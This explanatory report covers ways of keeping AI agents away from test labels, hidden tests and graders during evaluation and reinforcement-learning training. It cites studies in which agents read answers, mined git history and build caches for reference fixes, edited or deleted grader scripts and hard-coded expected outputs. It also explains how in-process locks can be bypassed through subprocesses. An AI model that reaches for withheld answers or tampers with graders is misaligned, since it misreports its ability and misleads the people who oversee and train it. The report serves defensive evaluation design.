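# Restricting AI agents' access to held-out data during training: enforcement options, guarantees and running costs

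## Agents, workspaces and held-out data

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it work through a task in many steps. It opens files, edits code, runs programs, reads the output and tries again. Researchers now give agents machine-learning engineering tasks. The agent gets a dataset and some starter code, writes a program that trains a model, and receives a score for how well that model predicts data the agent should not have seen. People use these scores to compare agents, and developers also use them to train agents.

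Both uses fail if the agent can reach the answers. The training code, the grading code and the data for both are often in one directory, and a program the agent starts there can usually open any of these files. A high score may then reflect access to the answers rather than skill. Restricting access means arranging files, permissions, network connections and grading so that the agent can't reach the answers while it works. Some arrangements only make a leak less likely, while others rule out a whole class of leaks. Many arrangements add running time.

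### Training, validation and test data

Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will default, and has records of 10,000 past loans. Each record has inputs (income, debts, payment history) and a label, repaid or defaulted. An engineer divides the records at random into a training set of 6,000 loans, a validation set of 2,000 and a test set of 2,000. The model learns its parameters from the training set. The engineer uses the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose its settings, and uses the test set only after making those choices, to score the chosen model once.

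*Cross-validation*, a chapter in the user guide of the popular Python library scikit-learn, explains why data is held back. A model that merely repeated the labels it had already seen would score perfectly on those examples but predict nothing useful about new cases. An engineer who keeps adjusting settings until the test score peaks also lets knowledge of the test set into the model, even without training on it. The guide therefore recommends choosing settings on a separate validation set.

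Suppose a finished model would classify a fraction p of all future loans correctly, the test loans resemble the future ones, and nobody used the test loans to build the model. Then its accuracy on n test loans has expected value p and standard error √(p(1−p)/n). With p = 0.8 and n = 2,000, the standard error is about 0.009, so the test score is within two percentage points of p about 95 times in 100. If the model does depend on the test loans, its score can be far above p, and a larger test set does not correct this if the model has memorised the whole set.

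Even slight contact with held-out data can inflate a test score. An example in scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls* has 200 records with 10,000 random features each and random labels, so no model can be expected to beat 50 percent accuracy on new data. The flawed procedure uses all 200 records to pick the 25 features that best match the labels, and only then splits the data and trains a classifier on the training part. The classifier scores 76 percent on the test part, although it never trained on those records. When the features are picked using the training part alone, the score is 50 percent.

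Human scientists often let data leak between training and evaluation. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers, which they regard as a lower bound. When they corrected the errors in research on predicting civil wars, complex models no longer outperformed decades-old logistic regression. They note that prediction competitions avoid much of this leakage because a third party keeps the evaluation set and no participant has access before the competition ends. Outside competitions, a scientist usually has the entire dataset while building the model, as does an agent whose workspace contains every split.

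*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts that statisticians recommended locking test sets in a vault, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. Some evaluators are now keeping test data private. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme whose test data model developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

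### One episode from start to finish

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, built a benchmark around agents that do this kind of engineering, and one of its tasks is credit-risk classification. In a simplified version of that task, an episode (one run of an agent on one task) goes like this:

1. The runner, a program that manages the experiment, copies the task's files into a fresh directory. This is the workspace: the files, programs and permissions that the agent can use. It holds `train_model.py`, `evaluate.py`, the three data splits and a file of test labels, `test_labels.csv`.
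2. The agent reads the files and proposes edits, such as new input features or different model settings.
3. The runner applies the edits, keeps a record of them, and runs `train_model.py`, which fits a classifier and saves it.
4. The runner starts `evaluate.py`, the grader. It loads the saved classifier, collects predictions for the 2,000 test loans, compares them with `test_labels.csv` and prints an accuracy, say 0.81. This is the reported metric.
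5. The runner stores the score with its logs. If it keeps a clean copy of the grading code outside the workspace, it also computes a trusted metric, which the agent's edits to the grader cannot affect.

Now suppose the reported metric rises to 0.95. The agent may have found a better model, as it was asked to, or `train_model.py` may have opened `test_labels.csv` and used the labels for training. Atinafu and Cohen call the second case train/test leakage, which occurs when the training procedure gains access to held-out artifacts or to any file that reveals them. Held-out artifacts include test inputs, test labels, hidden tests, reference solutions and copies of these. A leak file is a file that is not the test set but discloses part of it, such as an exported table of labels.

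The agent may instead have edited `evaluate.py` to print a larger number. This is grader tampering, a change to the code that computes or reports the score (Atinafu and Cohen call it "evaluator tampering").

The trusted metric exposes tampering, since the clean grader still returns 0.81, but it doesn't expose leakage. A classifier that learned the test labels does get 95 percent of those 2,000 loans right, so both metrics give the same score, and both overstate its accuracy on new applicants. Atinafu and Cohen therefore detect leakage from logs of which files the training code opened. An agent might use the labels only to choose the cut-off between "repay" and "default", gaining a point or two without making the score look unusual.

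They ran their agents under four policies, or trust regimes, which close off leakage, tampering, both or neither.

### Secrecy and integrity

Leakage is a failure of secrecy, in which the agent reads something it should not. If the agent changes something it should not, that is tampering, a failure of integrity. The files in the credit-risk workspace need different combinations of secrecy and integrity protection.

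| File | May the agent read it? | May the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| `train_model.py` | Yes | Yes |
| Training and validation data | Yes | Yes, in its own copy |
| `evaluate.py` | Usually harmless | No |
| Test inputs | Not before grading | No |
| `test_labels.csv` | No | No |

Making a file read-only prevents changes to it but doesn't keep its contents secret. The label file needs both protections, since false or leaked labels would corrupt the score.

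*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman on the research blog of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), makes a similar distinction in different terms. It defines solution contamination as a case where "a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution to an evaluation task". A longer CAISI account treats access as improper if the information goes beyond both what the evaluators intended and what the agent would have in the real setting that the task imitates. For example, a programmer fixing a new bug cannot look up how somebody later fixed it. Train/test leakage in the credit-risk task is solution contamination by this definition, because a bank does not have records of next year's defaults.

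CAISI's term means something different from training data contamination, in which benchmark material gets into the language model's training data. An agent can look up the answer to a task even when the task is newer than the agent. It can also find answers without the internet. CAISI found that agents had discovered a solution string accidentally included in a configuration file.

Hamin and Edelman's other category, grader gaming, is broader than grader tampering. It covers any submission that exploits a gap in the scoring, such as code that hard-codes the tests' expected values, even if the agent never touches the grader.

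CAISI's logs show that protecting the integrity of test files does not keep solutions secret. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark where agents repair real past bugs in open-source software, several models edited the test files. This had no effect because the scoring system restores those files before grading. In the same collection of runs, however, OpenAI's o3 solved two tasks after looking up newer versions of the code, which already contained the repair. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* accordingly lists the remedies separately: preventing agents from editing the files used in scoring, and removing artifacts that reveal the solution.

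Successful contamination was rare in those logs, at 0.3 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and 0.1 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Both figures are lower bounds and come from models released in 2025 or earlier. CAISI saw many more attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways than successes, so the two should be counted separately. An attempt is a try at reaching a held-out artifact, and a success is an attempt that obtains it.

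### Two senses of "during training"

In the credit-risk episode, the agent trains a classifier while its own parameters stay fixed, and "during training" means while the agent and its code are working on that classifier. But developers also train agents. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the agent attempt thousands of tasks, gives each attempt a score, called a reward, and adjusts the agent's parameters to make behavior that preceded high scores more likely.

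The Qwen Team (2026) describes in *The Verification Horizon* how it makes such tasks from real software projects. An automated pipeline takes a code change that fixed a reported problem, separates the fix from its accompanying tests, and restores the project to its earlier, broken state. The agent gets a description of the problem and must repair the code, and the reward depends on whether the tests pass. A valid set of tests must fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one.

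The data a developer must withhold depends on the task. In the credit-risk workspace, it is the test inputs and labels. In a repair task, it is the original fix and the hidden tests, including any copy in the project's own history. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training agents by reinforcement learning, defines a leak in forecasting and trading tasks as any data dated after the agent's first decision. The two senses can also coincide, since a developer could use the credit-risk task itself to train agents, with test accuracy as the reward.

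A leak of held-out data during training changes the agent itself. When a fixed agent leaks test labels into a classifier, the damage is limited to one bad score, and the evaluator can discard the episode. *One to More, More to One* (2026) trains software-repair agents with a reward rule that makes the effect of a leak easy to calculate. The agent attempts each task G times, and the rule compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others. If k attempts pass, each pass gets a weight of (G − k)/(G − 1) and each failure gets −k/(G − 1). With eight attempts and one pass, the pass gets 1 and each failure gets −1/7. If the passing attempt found a copy of the fix, the update pushes the agent strongly towards finding copies and slightly away from each of the seven honest attempts. This is worst on the hardest tasks, where honest passes are scarce. Running the tests can't reveal the leak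 because, as *One to More, More to One* points out, a leaked fix may be perfectly correct code.

The Qwen Team found that the agent retrieved solution material in 4.32 percent of attempts at its training tasks. Of those attempts, 72.34 percent passed, compared with 59.99 percent of all attempts. The correlation between retrieval and passing is weak (0.054) and doesn't prove that retrieval caused the passes, but reinforcement learning can amplify a small advantage over many updates.

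Shortcuts also appeared outside the training tasks. On three versions of SWE-bench, a model trained without any check on such behaviour took a suspicious shortcut in 37.76 percent of runs, compared with 1.31 percent for a model trained with a monitor that penalised shortcuts. Adding up the Qwen Team's figures gives the unmonitored model a pass rate of 68.8 percent and the monitored one 61.1 percent. Without the passes that involved a shortcut, the rates are 40.2 and 60.5 percent, so choosing by overall pass rate would have favoured the wrong model. The 40.2 percent probably understates the unmonitored model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without a shortcut. The 1.31 percent may also be too low, because the same monitor both penalised and counted shortcuts, and would have missed any it could not recognise.

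Other developers ran into the same problem in 2026. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that, in both training and evaluation runs, agents copied from reference implementations that remained in the environment. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes solution leakage as a recurring failure in repair tasks and warns that training can reinforce it. In *Avalon-M1*, the most frequent source of leaks was text that the environment returned to the agent. In one set of tasks, the environment listed the hidden tests by name after every failed submission.

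### The threat model

A threat model states what kind of adversary a defence has to stop. Here it is an agent that tries to raise its score with a developer's ordinary tools: a text editor, a command line, a Python interpreter, a package installer and sometimes a web connection. The agent need not intend to cheat. Listing a directory is normal engineering, and it reveals the answers if they are stored there. CAISI's *Background* also leaves intent out of its definition of cheating. A solution counts if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or understood that it was doing so.

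Agents can find held-out answers with ordinary tools. CAISI cites the evaluation company Scale AI, which found models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance dropped by about 15 percent.

Atinafu and Cohen leave out escapes from the operating system, attacks on its kernel, and side channels (indirect signals such as timing). Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, argue that benchmarks of hacking ability should not make these exclusions, because they test the skill of breaking into systems. They distinguish inner protections, which constrain how the agent behaves, from outer protections, which are built into the environment. For security benchmarks they want outer protections: hardware-enforced isolation, and separate privilege domains for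 the agent and the answers, so that none of the agent's permissions extend to the answer files.

An agent that builds credit-risk classifiers has less reason to attack its container, the isolated compartment in which its programs run. But Abdelnabi and colleagues note that container escapes are a known type of vulnerability and that the exploits agents write are growing more sophisticated. A file permission that blocks every ordinary read of `test_labels.csv` therefore guarantees secrecy only if the agent uses ordinary tools and doesn't attack the operating system.

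## An experiment with four access regimes

Atinafu and Cohen tested ordinary barriers like these in a March 2026 study. For each of four trust regimes, they recorded how often training code reached held-out data, how often an edit to the grader took effect, and how long an episode lasted.

### Two locks and four regimes

The regimes are the four ways of setting two locks, one on the held-out data and one on the grader.

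- `mutable` has both locks off. The agent's code can read every file in the workspace and edit the grader.
- `evalhashlock` locks the grader and leaves the held-out data readable.
- `train_deny` refuses reads of held-out data during training and leaves the grader editable.
- `full_locked` has both locks on.

The data lock blocks files by path. Atinafu and Cohen tag the paths in the workspace according to what the files hold, to distinguish a read of `test_labels.csv` from a read of the training set. While `train_model.py` runs, code inside the same process logs the files the script tries to open. The script can open the test labels when the lock is off, but gets a permission error when it is on. The lock applies only during training, because the grader has to open the labels later in the episode to compute a score.

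Tagging by path protects only the paths that someone has listed. If a copy of the labels is stored under an unlisted path, the lock treats it as an ordinary file.

The grader lock uses a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing one character of `evaluate.py` changes its hash, so the runner can detect any edit by comparing the current hash with the original hash. The runner also computes the trusted metric with its clean copy of the grading code.

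Each episode ends with a score and an integrity label. The detectors assign the label using the log of the agent's edits, the log of opened files, and any gap between the reported and trusted metrics. They count leakage and tampering separately, and attempts separately from successes. Any edit to `evaluate.py` counts as an attempt at tampering. If the two metrics disagree but the logs show no sign of interference, the label is "inconclusive". Atinafu and Cohen call this case drift, and it can have an innocent cause because some programs give slightly different numbers from one run to the next.

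### Tasks, models and agents

Atinafu and Cohen ran 40 episodes on each of three tasks, 120 in total, using three kinds of agent. The tasks were the credit-risk problem, image classification, and judging the sentiment of sentences.

The scripted agent is a fixed attack that carries out one of the two forbidden actions, editing the grader or using held-out data in training, whatever the task. The no-op agent proposes no changes, so the runner trains and scores the starter code. The two natural agents are language models that receive the task and propose their own changes to files as patches, which the runner applies.

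The study used two small language models that were already old when it came out. One was a TinyLlama chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, which dates from about the end of December 2023 according to its commit history on Hugging Face. The other was a Qwen1.5 chat model with 7 billion parameters, whose commit history includes file edits from February 2024. According to the model card, Qwen trained the Qwen1.5 chat models with supervised finetuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and direct preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The card has no mention of reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools, a method developers now use to train many coding agents.

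### Scripted attacks

| Regime | Scripted leakage | Scripted tampering | Compromised by either route |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mutable` | Succeeds | Succeeds | Yes |
| `evalhashlock` | Succeeds | Blocked | Yes |
| `train_deny` | Blocked | Succeeds | Yes |
| `full_locked` | Blocked | Blocked | 0 of 120 episodes |

Each lock stopped one attack and did nothing about the other.

Zero successes in 120 episodes doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If each episode had an independent probability p of compromise, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^120. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.030, so an exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0 to 3.0 percent.

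That interval is less informative than it looks because it describes random variation between episodes, and a scripted attack hardly varies. Each time, the script tries to open a tagged file and the lock prevents it. Running 12,000 episodes would lower the upper limit to about 0.03 percent but would provide no more evidence about attacks that take another route.

Most of the table follows from the design if the code has no bugs, because Atinafu and Cohen scripted two actions and built one lock against each. The experiment is still a useful test of the code, since security checks often do have bugs, and a lock that failed against the action it was built to stop would be worthless. But their description of the scripted runs as measuring the worst case seems too strong, because a worst-case attacker would try something else after getting the permission error.

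Besides escapes from the operating system, Atinafu and Cohen name two other gaps in their regimes: poisoned training data, and manipulation of the metric that leaves the hash unchanged. Such manipulation is possible because a hash of `evaluate.py` covers only that file, while the grader also depends on configuration files, saved models and installed packages. They list checks on these dependencies as future work.

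Results are less clear-cut when agents choose their own shortcuts. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs, in workspaces that resembled common practice. The models took shortcuts in 6.5 percent of runs. Four measures each lowered that rate when used alone: reducing the agent's access to files (to 4.1 percent), hardening the boundary around the grader (3.8 percent), randomising intermediate outputs (5.2 percent) and verifying each step (4.4 percent). Using all four together lowered it to 0.8 percent.

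The separate reductions in Thaman's experiment add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the 6.5 there were to remove. Unless this is sampling noise, some shortcuts could be blocked by more than one remedy. The two locks in Atinafu and Cohen's table don't overlap, because each scripted attack takes exactly one route. Thaman's results also follow partly from the experiment's design, since an agent can't read a directory that has been removed. But the agents were free to switch to another shortcut when one was closed, and they mostly didn't.

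### A control group that changes nothing

Atinafu and Cohen used the no-op agent to check whether their detectors would wrongly flag honest agents, and found no false alarms under any regime. Under `mutable`, the reported and trusted metrics disagreed in 7 of 120 TinyLlama episodes (5.8 percent) and 4 of 120 Qwen episodes (3.3 percent). The logs contained no evidence of interference, and the detectors labelled these episodes inconclusive.

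Without the inconclusive label, a rule that treated any gap between the metrics as tampering would have falsely flagged 11 of 240 episodes. The difference between the language models (7 episodes versus 4) is probably chance, since the choice of model can't much affect an agent that makes no edits.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence. It shows that the starter code trains without touching a tagged file and that an unedited grader passes the hash check. But false alarms usually come from honest activity that resembles cheating, and the no-op agent does nothing. An honest engineer might list a directory that contains the labels, write a loader that opens every table in a folder, or add a line to `evaluate.py` that prints a second metric. Measuring how often the detectors wrongly flag such actions requires agents that take them.

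Thaman's benchmark, which also classifies runs by fixed rules applied to logs, gives some idea of the error rate when agents are actually working. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false positives (6 percent), all borderline cases in which the agent had listed a directory but made no later use of what it found. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed shortcuts.

A test with a no-op agent also can't show whether the access restrictions interfere with legitimate work. A permission error could crash a legitimate training run, and an agent might waste its remaining steps trying to fix it. Thaman measured this effect and found that agents completed 83.2 percent of tasks in the ordinary environment and 82.8 percent in the hardened one, a difference well within what chance could produce. This result is reassuring about hardening in general, but it may not apply to `train_deny`,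 which leaves the forbidden file visible and refuses to open it, whereas Thaman removed such files from view.

### Edits to the grader by natural agents

The natural agents, which proposed their own edits, changed `evaluate.py` in half of the episodes. The changes took effect under `mutable` and `train_deny`, but not under the two regimes that lock the grader.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), a later test of cheating on machine-learning tasks, cites this result as "evaluator manipulation in ∼50% of natural-agent episodes". The counting rule ignores what an edit was for, so the figure doesn't show that the models were trying to cheat half of the time, as the phrase suggests. A model that corrected a spelling mistake in a comment would count, and so would a 1.1-billion-parameter model that had lost track of which file it was supposed to improve.

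Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) applied a similar rule to stronger agents in *EvilGenie*. They gave three commercial coding agents hard programming-contest problems in workspaces where the agents could edit the test script and test cases. They flagged every run that edited or deleted these files, then read the flagged runs. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, the rule flagged six runs, all by Google's Gemini CLI. In five, the agent deleted the test script after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it edited the script to correct what it treated as an error in input and output handling, and also removed the time limit. Gabor and colleagues classed the sixth run as reward hacking, though its solution was correct and also passed the original tests.

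So all six runs contained correct solutions. Four other runs on the same problems cheated by writing the expected answers into the program, which doesn't require changing the test files. In this small sample, the rule flagged no run that needed the edit to pass, and it missed the four that hard-coded answers. Gabor and colleagues note that some edits to test files could be benign, such as adding useful comments.

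Locking the grader is still reasonable, because an accidental edit can corrupt a score as thoroughly as a deliberate one. The finding that agents edited the grader in half of the episodes is relevant to deciding whether to lock it, but is nearly useless for estimating how often language models try to cheat unless someone also reads the edits.

The rate of 0.5 that Atinafu and Cohen report is also suspiciously round. There were two natural agents, so the rate could be exactly one half simply because one edited the grader in every episode and the other in none. If each of 120 episodes were instead an independent coin toss, the chance of exactly 60 edits would be about 7 percent, and the chance of exactly 60 under both `mutable` and `train_deny` would be about half of one percent. This inference from the arithmetic fails if 0.5 is a rounded figure.

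If the inference is right, the sample would consist of two agents, one of which edits graders, and the 120 episodes would mostly be repetitions. With one grader-editing agent out of two, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from 1.3 to 98.7 percent. A rate of one half would then reflect which agents were chosen, and adding another agent could change it to one third or two thirds.

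### No logged attempts at leakage

In all four regimes, the detectors recorded no attempts by natural agents to read held-out data during training. The agents took nothing even under `mutable`, where nothing stopped them, so there was no leakage for `train_deny` to block. The only evidence that it blocks leakage comes from the scripted attack.

Atinafu and Cohen present the natural results as behaviour under their own prompts and tasks, not as a claim about language models in general. Lack of ability could partly explain why the models didn't try to leak the labels. To leak them through a patch, a model has to notice the label file, see that it would help, and write working code that uses it in training. A small chat model may not manage all three steps, whereas an agent with a command line may come across the labels just by looking around.

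More capable agents do take such opportunities. In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the task directory, found the grader's index, and copied the identifiers from it in two steps. When Thaman hid the index, o3 solved the task honestly. Atinafu and Cohen could not observe this change from leaking to honest work in their natural runs.

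Training method may matter as well as size. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same base model but different later training. DeepSeek-V3, trained mainly on examples, took shortcuts in 0.6 percent of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. This is only one pair of models, and their training also differed in other ways. Still, the Qwen chat model's training is closer to DeepSeek-V3's than to DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, which is one more reason not to expect the same restraint from today's agents. On one task in *BAITBENCH*, frontier agents frequently read test labels despite instructions not to.

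Atinafu and Cohen point out a further problem with the count of zero. Their logger runs inside the training program's process, so it can miss files opened by any second program that the training program starts (a subprocess). The zero therefore covers only logged attempts. Small models writing simple patches probably didn't make many hidden attempts, but the experiment can't rule them out.

The same gap weakens the lock, because the check can't refuse a read it misses. A program can bypass the check by starting a subprocess, which is routine and requires no attack on the operating system. `train_deny` as built is best described as a guard against direct reads by the training program, and the 0 of 120 under `full_locked` has the same limit. Atinafu and Cohen suggest sandboxing the program or tracing its requests to the operating system, both of which put the check outside the process being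 monitored.

### Running time

Overhead here is (m − m₀)/m₀, where m is the median episode length under a given regime and m₀ is the median under `mutable` with the same kind of agent.

| Regime | No-op agent | Natural agents |
|---|---|---|
| `evalhashlock` | – | 25–31% |
| `train_deny` | – | Single digits |
| `full_locked` | About 2% | 25–31% |

The range of 25 to 31 percent covers the two language models and the two regimes that lock the grader. If an episode takes ten minutes under `mutable`, `full_locked` would add 12 seconds with a no-op agent and between two and a half and just over three minutes with a natural one. Over 120 episodes run one after another, the added time would total 24 minutes with the no-op agent and five or six hours with the natural one.

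Atinafu and Cohen attribute the overhead to additional integrity checks and to computing the trusted metric. This fits the gap between the regimes, because `train_deny`, which has no grader to verify, adds little overhead, and the two regimes that lock the grader add about the same amount. It fits the gap between the agents less well, because checking a hash and running a clean grader should take about as long whichever agent wrote the training code. If those jobs take 12 seconds in a ten-minute no-op episode, they would amount to 25 percent only in a 48-second episode. Unless the patches cut the training drastically, natural episodes should be longer than no-op episodes, since they also include the time the language model spends writing its patches.

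Another factor probably contributes to the difference in running time, possibly the agents' edits to the grader. Under `mutable`, an agent that breaks or simplifies `evaluate.py` may also shorten the grading step, which would make the baseline artificially fast. Under a grader lock, the full evaluation runs every time. Part of the 25 to 31 percent would then be time spent on proper grading, which an honest agent would also have needed under `mutable`. Comparing running times only among episodes where the agent left the grader alone would show whether this explanation is right.

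Medians can also mislead when the data fall into two clusters, as they might if one natural agent always edits the grader and the other never does. Suppose 120 episodes take either 100 or 130 seconds. With 61 short episodes and 59 long ones, the median is 100 seconds. If two of the short episodes become long, the median rises to 130 seconds, a 30 percent overhead, even though the other 118 take as long as before. Whether anything like this happened depends on how the two agents' episodes were pooled, but the possibility is a reason to want the whole distribution before budgeting for a 30 percent slowdown.

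The overhead of `train_deny` is easier to interpret, with one reservation. No natural agent was caught trying to access held-out data, so the single-digit overhead comes from monitoring file opens. It includes almost nothing for what follows a refusal, when a training run may crash and the agent has to work out why and try again. The overhead would be higher for an agent that is often refused access.

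## What to withhold and where copies of it lie

The `train_deny` lock covered only the paths that somebody had tagged. Every barrier depends on such a list, so the task designer has to work out what would give the answer away and where each copy is. The designer can then delete an item from the workspace, deny access to it while it stays on the machine or the network, or supply it once the agent has finished and grading begins.

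### An inventory

| Item | What it reveals | Does honest work need it? | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test labels | The answers | No | Supply at grading |
| Test inputs | The questions, and often a way to the answers | Sometimes, for methods that learn from unlabelled data | Supply at grading, or give the agent other unlabelled data |
| Leak files | Some of the labels, or close guesses at them | No | Delete |
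| Hidden tests | The exact behaviour that earns the score | No, but it needs the project's existing tests | Supply at grading |
| Reference solutions | A complete passing answer | No | Delete |
| Grader source | The scoring rule, and sometimes expected values | It needs the rule, rarely the code | State the rule, keep the code outside |
| Later repository history | The fix and its tests | No | Delete |
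| Installed packages and build caches | Sometimes a finished copy of the code to be written | Yes, apart from copies of the target project | Delete those copies, keep the rest |
| Public copies on the web | Any of the above | Sometimes, for documentation and package downloads | Deny by egress control |

An agent can often label test inputs itself, so withholding only the labels may not be enough. In a sentiment task, a language model can read the test sentences, judge their sentiment and train the classifier on those judgements. If the inputs come from a public dataset, the agent can match them against the published version and get the true labels.

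The hidden tests in a repair task are usually a small part of the test suite. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes these suites as having mostly tests that already pass before the repair and protect existing behaviour, and a few that fail until somebody makes the requested change. An agent should have the passing tests to check that it hasn't broken anything. The designer needs to withhold only those that fail at first.

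An agent also has to know how its work will be scored. For example, a classifier tuned for accuracy uses a different cut-off from one tuned to limit a bank's losses. The agent can learn as much about the scoring from a written formula as from the grader's source code, without seeing the expected values and file paths that the code sometimes contains.

Installed software can reveal an answer even if it contains none of the source code. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026), a study from the coding-agent company Cursor, describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a small command-line program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that the bug had already been fixed, which pushed it towards looking for the fix instead of working one out.

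In *Avalon-M1*, agents had to write a C compiler in a workspace that contained a finished one, which was needed to assemble and link programs. One agent ran the finished compiler on the public test programs and stored the outputs in a lookup table. The table scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. Deleting the finished compiler would have broken the task, so the complete remedy was to generate new test programs for each build.

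Some answers never appear on the disk but leak through the text an environment returns. In *Avalon-M1*, leaks through returned text affected 60 of the 147 training environments, and some were in metadata or error messages. A designer has to check what the environment returns as well as what it stores.

### Copies in the project's history

Most software projects use Git, which saves a snapshot of the project, called a commit, each time a developer records a change. A repair task starts from the commit just before a fix. If the task designer copies the whole repository and restores the files to that commit, the copy still contains the later commits, including the fix.

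Deleting the names of those later commits doesn't delete their contents. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that a branch in Git is only a pointer to a commit. Removing the pointer leaves the commit in storage until a clean-up pass prunes it. By default, the clean-up keeps recent material and anything still listed in Git's log of past pointer positions. A repository can therefore still contain the fix even when an ordinary listing doesn't show it.

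Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AuraForge*, measured how often agents use such copies. They used SusVibes, an existing benchmark of 186 tasks. In each task, a feature has been removed from a real project and the agent must reimplement it from a description. Tests then check whether the new version works and is secure. The agents had access to the project history and the open network, but the prompt forbade retrieving the reference implementation. The study tested 26 combinations of agent software and language model, for a total of 5,174 runs.

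Agents retrieved the reference implementation in about 830 runs (16 percent), mostly through the project history. For one model, the rate was 40 percent.

Wang and colleagues counted a run as retrieval if the agent viewed the reference implementation or something derived directly from it. A rule-based scan flagged about a quarter of the runs, and a language model then read each flagged run and cleared roughly a third of them. The 16 percent leaves out any retrieval that the scan missed. It is also an average over the models they chose, so the 40 percent matters to anyone planning to use a single model. The prompt didn't prevent all retrieval, but they ran no comparison without the prohibition, so it isn't possible to tell how much the prompt helped.

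Wang and colleagues first hid the commits that contained the reference implementation, but in preliminary experiments agents still exploited the remaining history. A feature usually develops over many commits by different developers, so earlier versions and pieces of it survive when the final version is removed. To hide all of them, the designer would have to check every commit in the project, which Wang and colleagues judged infeasible. They now delete the whole history and ship each project as a single commit.

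The difficulty comes partly from the type of task. In a bug repair, the fix was written after the starting point, so removing everything after that date removes the fix. When the task is to restore a feature that the designer cut out of a working project, the feature existed before the starting point, so no cut-off date separates the useful history from the answer.

### Copies elsewhere on the disk

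Wang and colleagues found other copies after the history was deleted. Designers leave these copies behind when they prepare a task image, the frozen disk from which each workspace starts. They install the finished project so that its dependencies resolve and its build steps succeed, and only then roll the source code back. The build's output remains, and can include compiled files, an installed copy among the Python packages, and an archive in the package installer's cache. Agents even recovered projects from the Python packages that their own supporting software had brought into the workspace.

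*Maco-RL* reports that agents could reach copies of the withheld code in several sets of tasks. In one case the agent copied the missing code from a build directory, and in another it recovered the code from a parallel source directory and then repaired the import errors. The developers removed both kinds of directory, along with installed copies of the target projects and any history that exposed a fix.

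Wang and colleagues search for copies of the removed code by content. They regenerate the finished version of every file from which they removed code and compare it with every file in the image. This finds copies that a search by file name would miss because the designer didn't suspect them, but a comparison of text could still miss a compiled or compressed copy. The designer therefore also needs to know what the build process writes and where.

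Some matches should stay. Wang and colleagues delete the target project's own build output and installed copies, but they keep a dependency that includes the same code, because it is a legitimate part of the environment. The popular Python library `requests` is an awkward case because pip, Python's standard package installer, includes its own copy. If a task removes code from `requests`, the answer is therefore inside every copy of pip. The only remedy is to delete pip, which is acceptable if the tests run without it.

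After removing a copy, they run the task again. The security tests must still fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one, the functional tests must give the same results as before, and the command that starts the tests must be unchanged. If a deletion fails any of these checks, they don't apply it. If the image then still exposes the fix, they drop the task.

The same approach works for the credit-risk task. The designer first lists everything computed from the test labels or stored with them, such as the unsplit table of 10,000 loans, a file of exported predictions, or a classifier that a colleague trained on all the records. A search for `test_labels.csv` finds none of these, but a search for rows that match the test inputs finds the unsplit table.

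A file containing only 2,000 numbers has no inputs to match, but the designer can line it up with the test loans and correlate the numbers with the loans' labels. For unrelated numbers, the correlation has a standard error of about 1/√2,000, or 0.022, so a correlation of 0.2 is worth investigating. This check misses copied labels if the file lists them in a different order. Saved classifiers are harder to inspect because their parameters can hold memorised labels. The safest rule is to delete any classifier whose training data the designer can't account for.

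Agents will find some of the copies that designers miss. The *Avalon-M1* developers audited their environments before training and every one to three days during it. They merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, though not all concerned leaks.

A designer can also plant a copy to learn whether an agent would use it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this with planted solutions and tests in 89 command-line tasks. Every alarm corresponds to a real access, but the alarms cover only the planted material, so the measured access rate is a lower bound. The method measures an agent's willingness to use a copy but doesn't help locate forgotten ones.

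### SWE-bench's repair of its images

SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark to have shipped repository history from after a task's starting point. CAISI saw Anthropic's Opus 4 view such later commits in SWE-bench Verified, but never saw it view the official fix for the bug it was working on. According to Jain, SWE-bench has since removed later history from its images, with further clean-up in early 2026. Images that people had already downloaded are unchanged, and Cursor was still using older ones when it ran its study.

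The clean-up also varied by programming language. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) inspected the images for SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in languages other than Python. The code that built the images removed later history only from Python projects. For the others, it cut the link to the online original but left the local history intact, including the reference fixes. Some task descriptions contained an identifier that led to the right commit. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, reports the same fault in another benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench.

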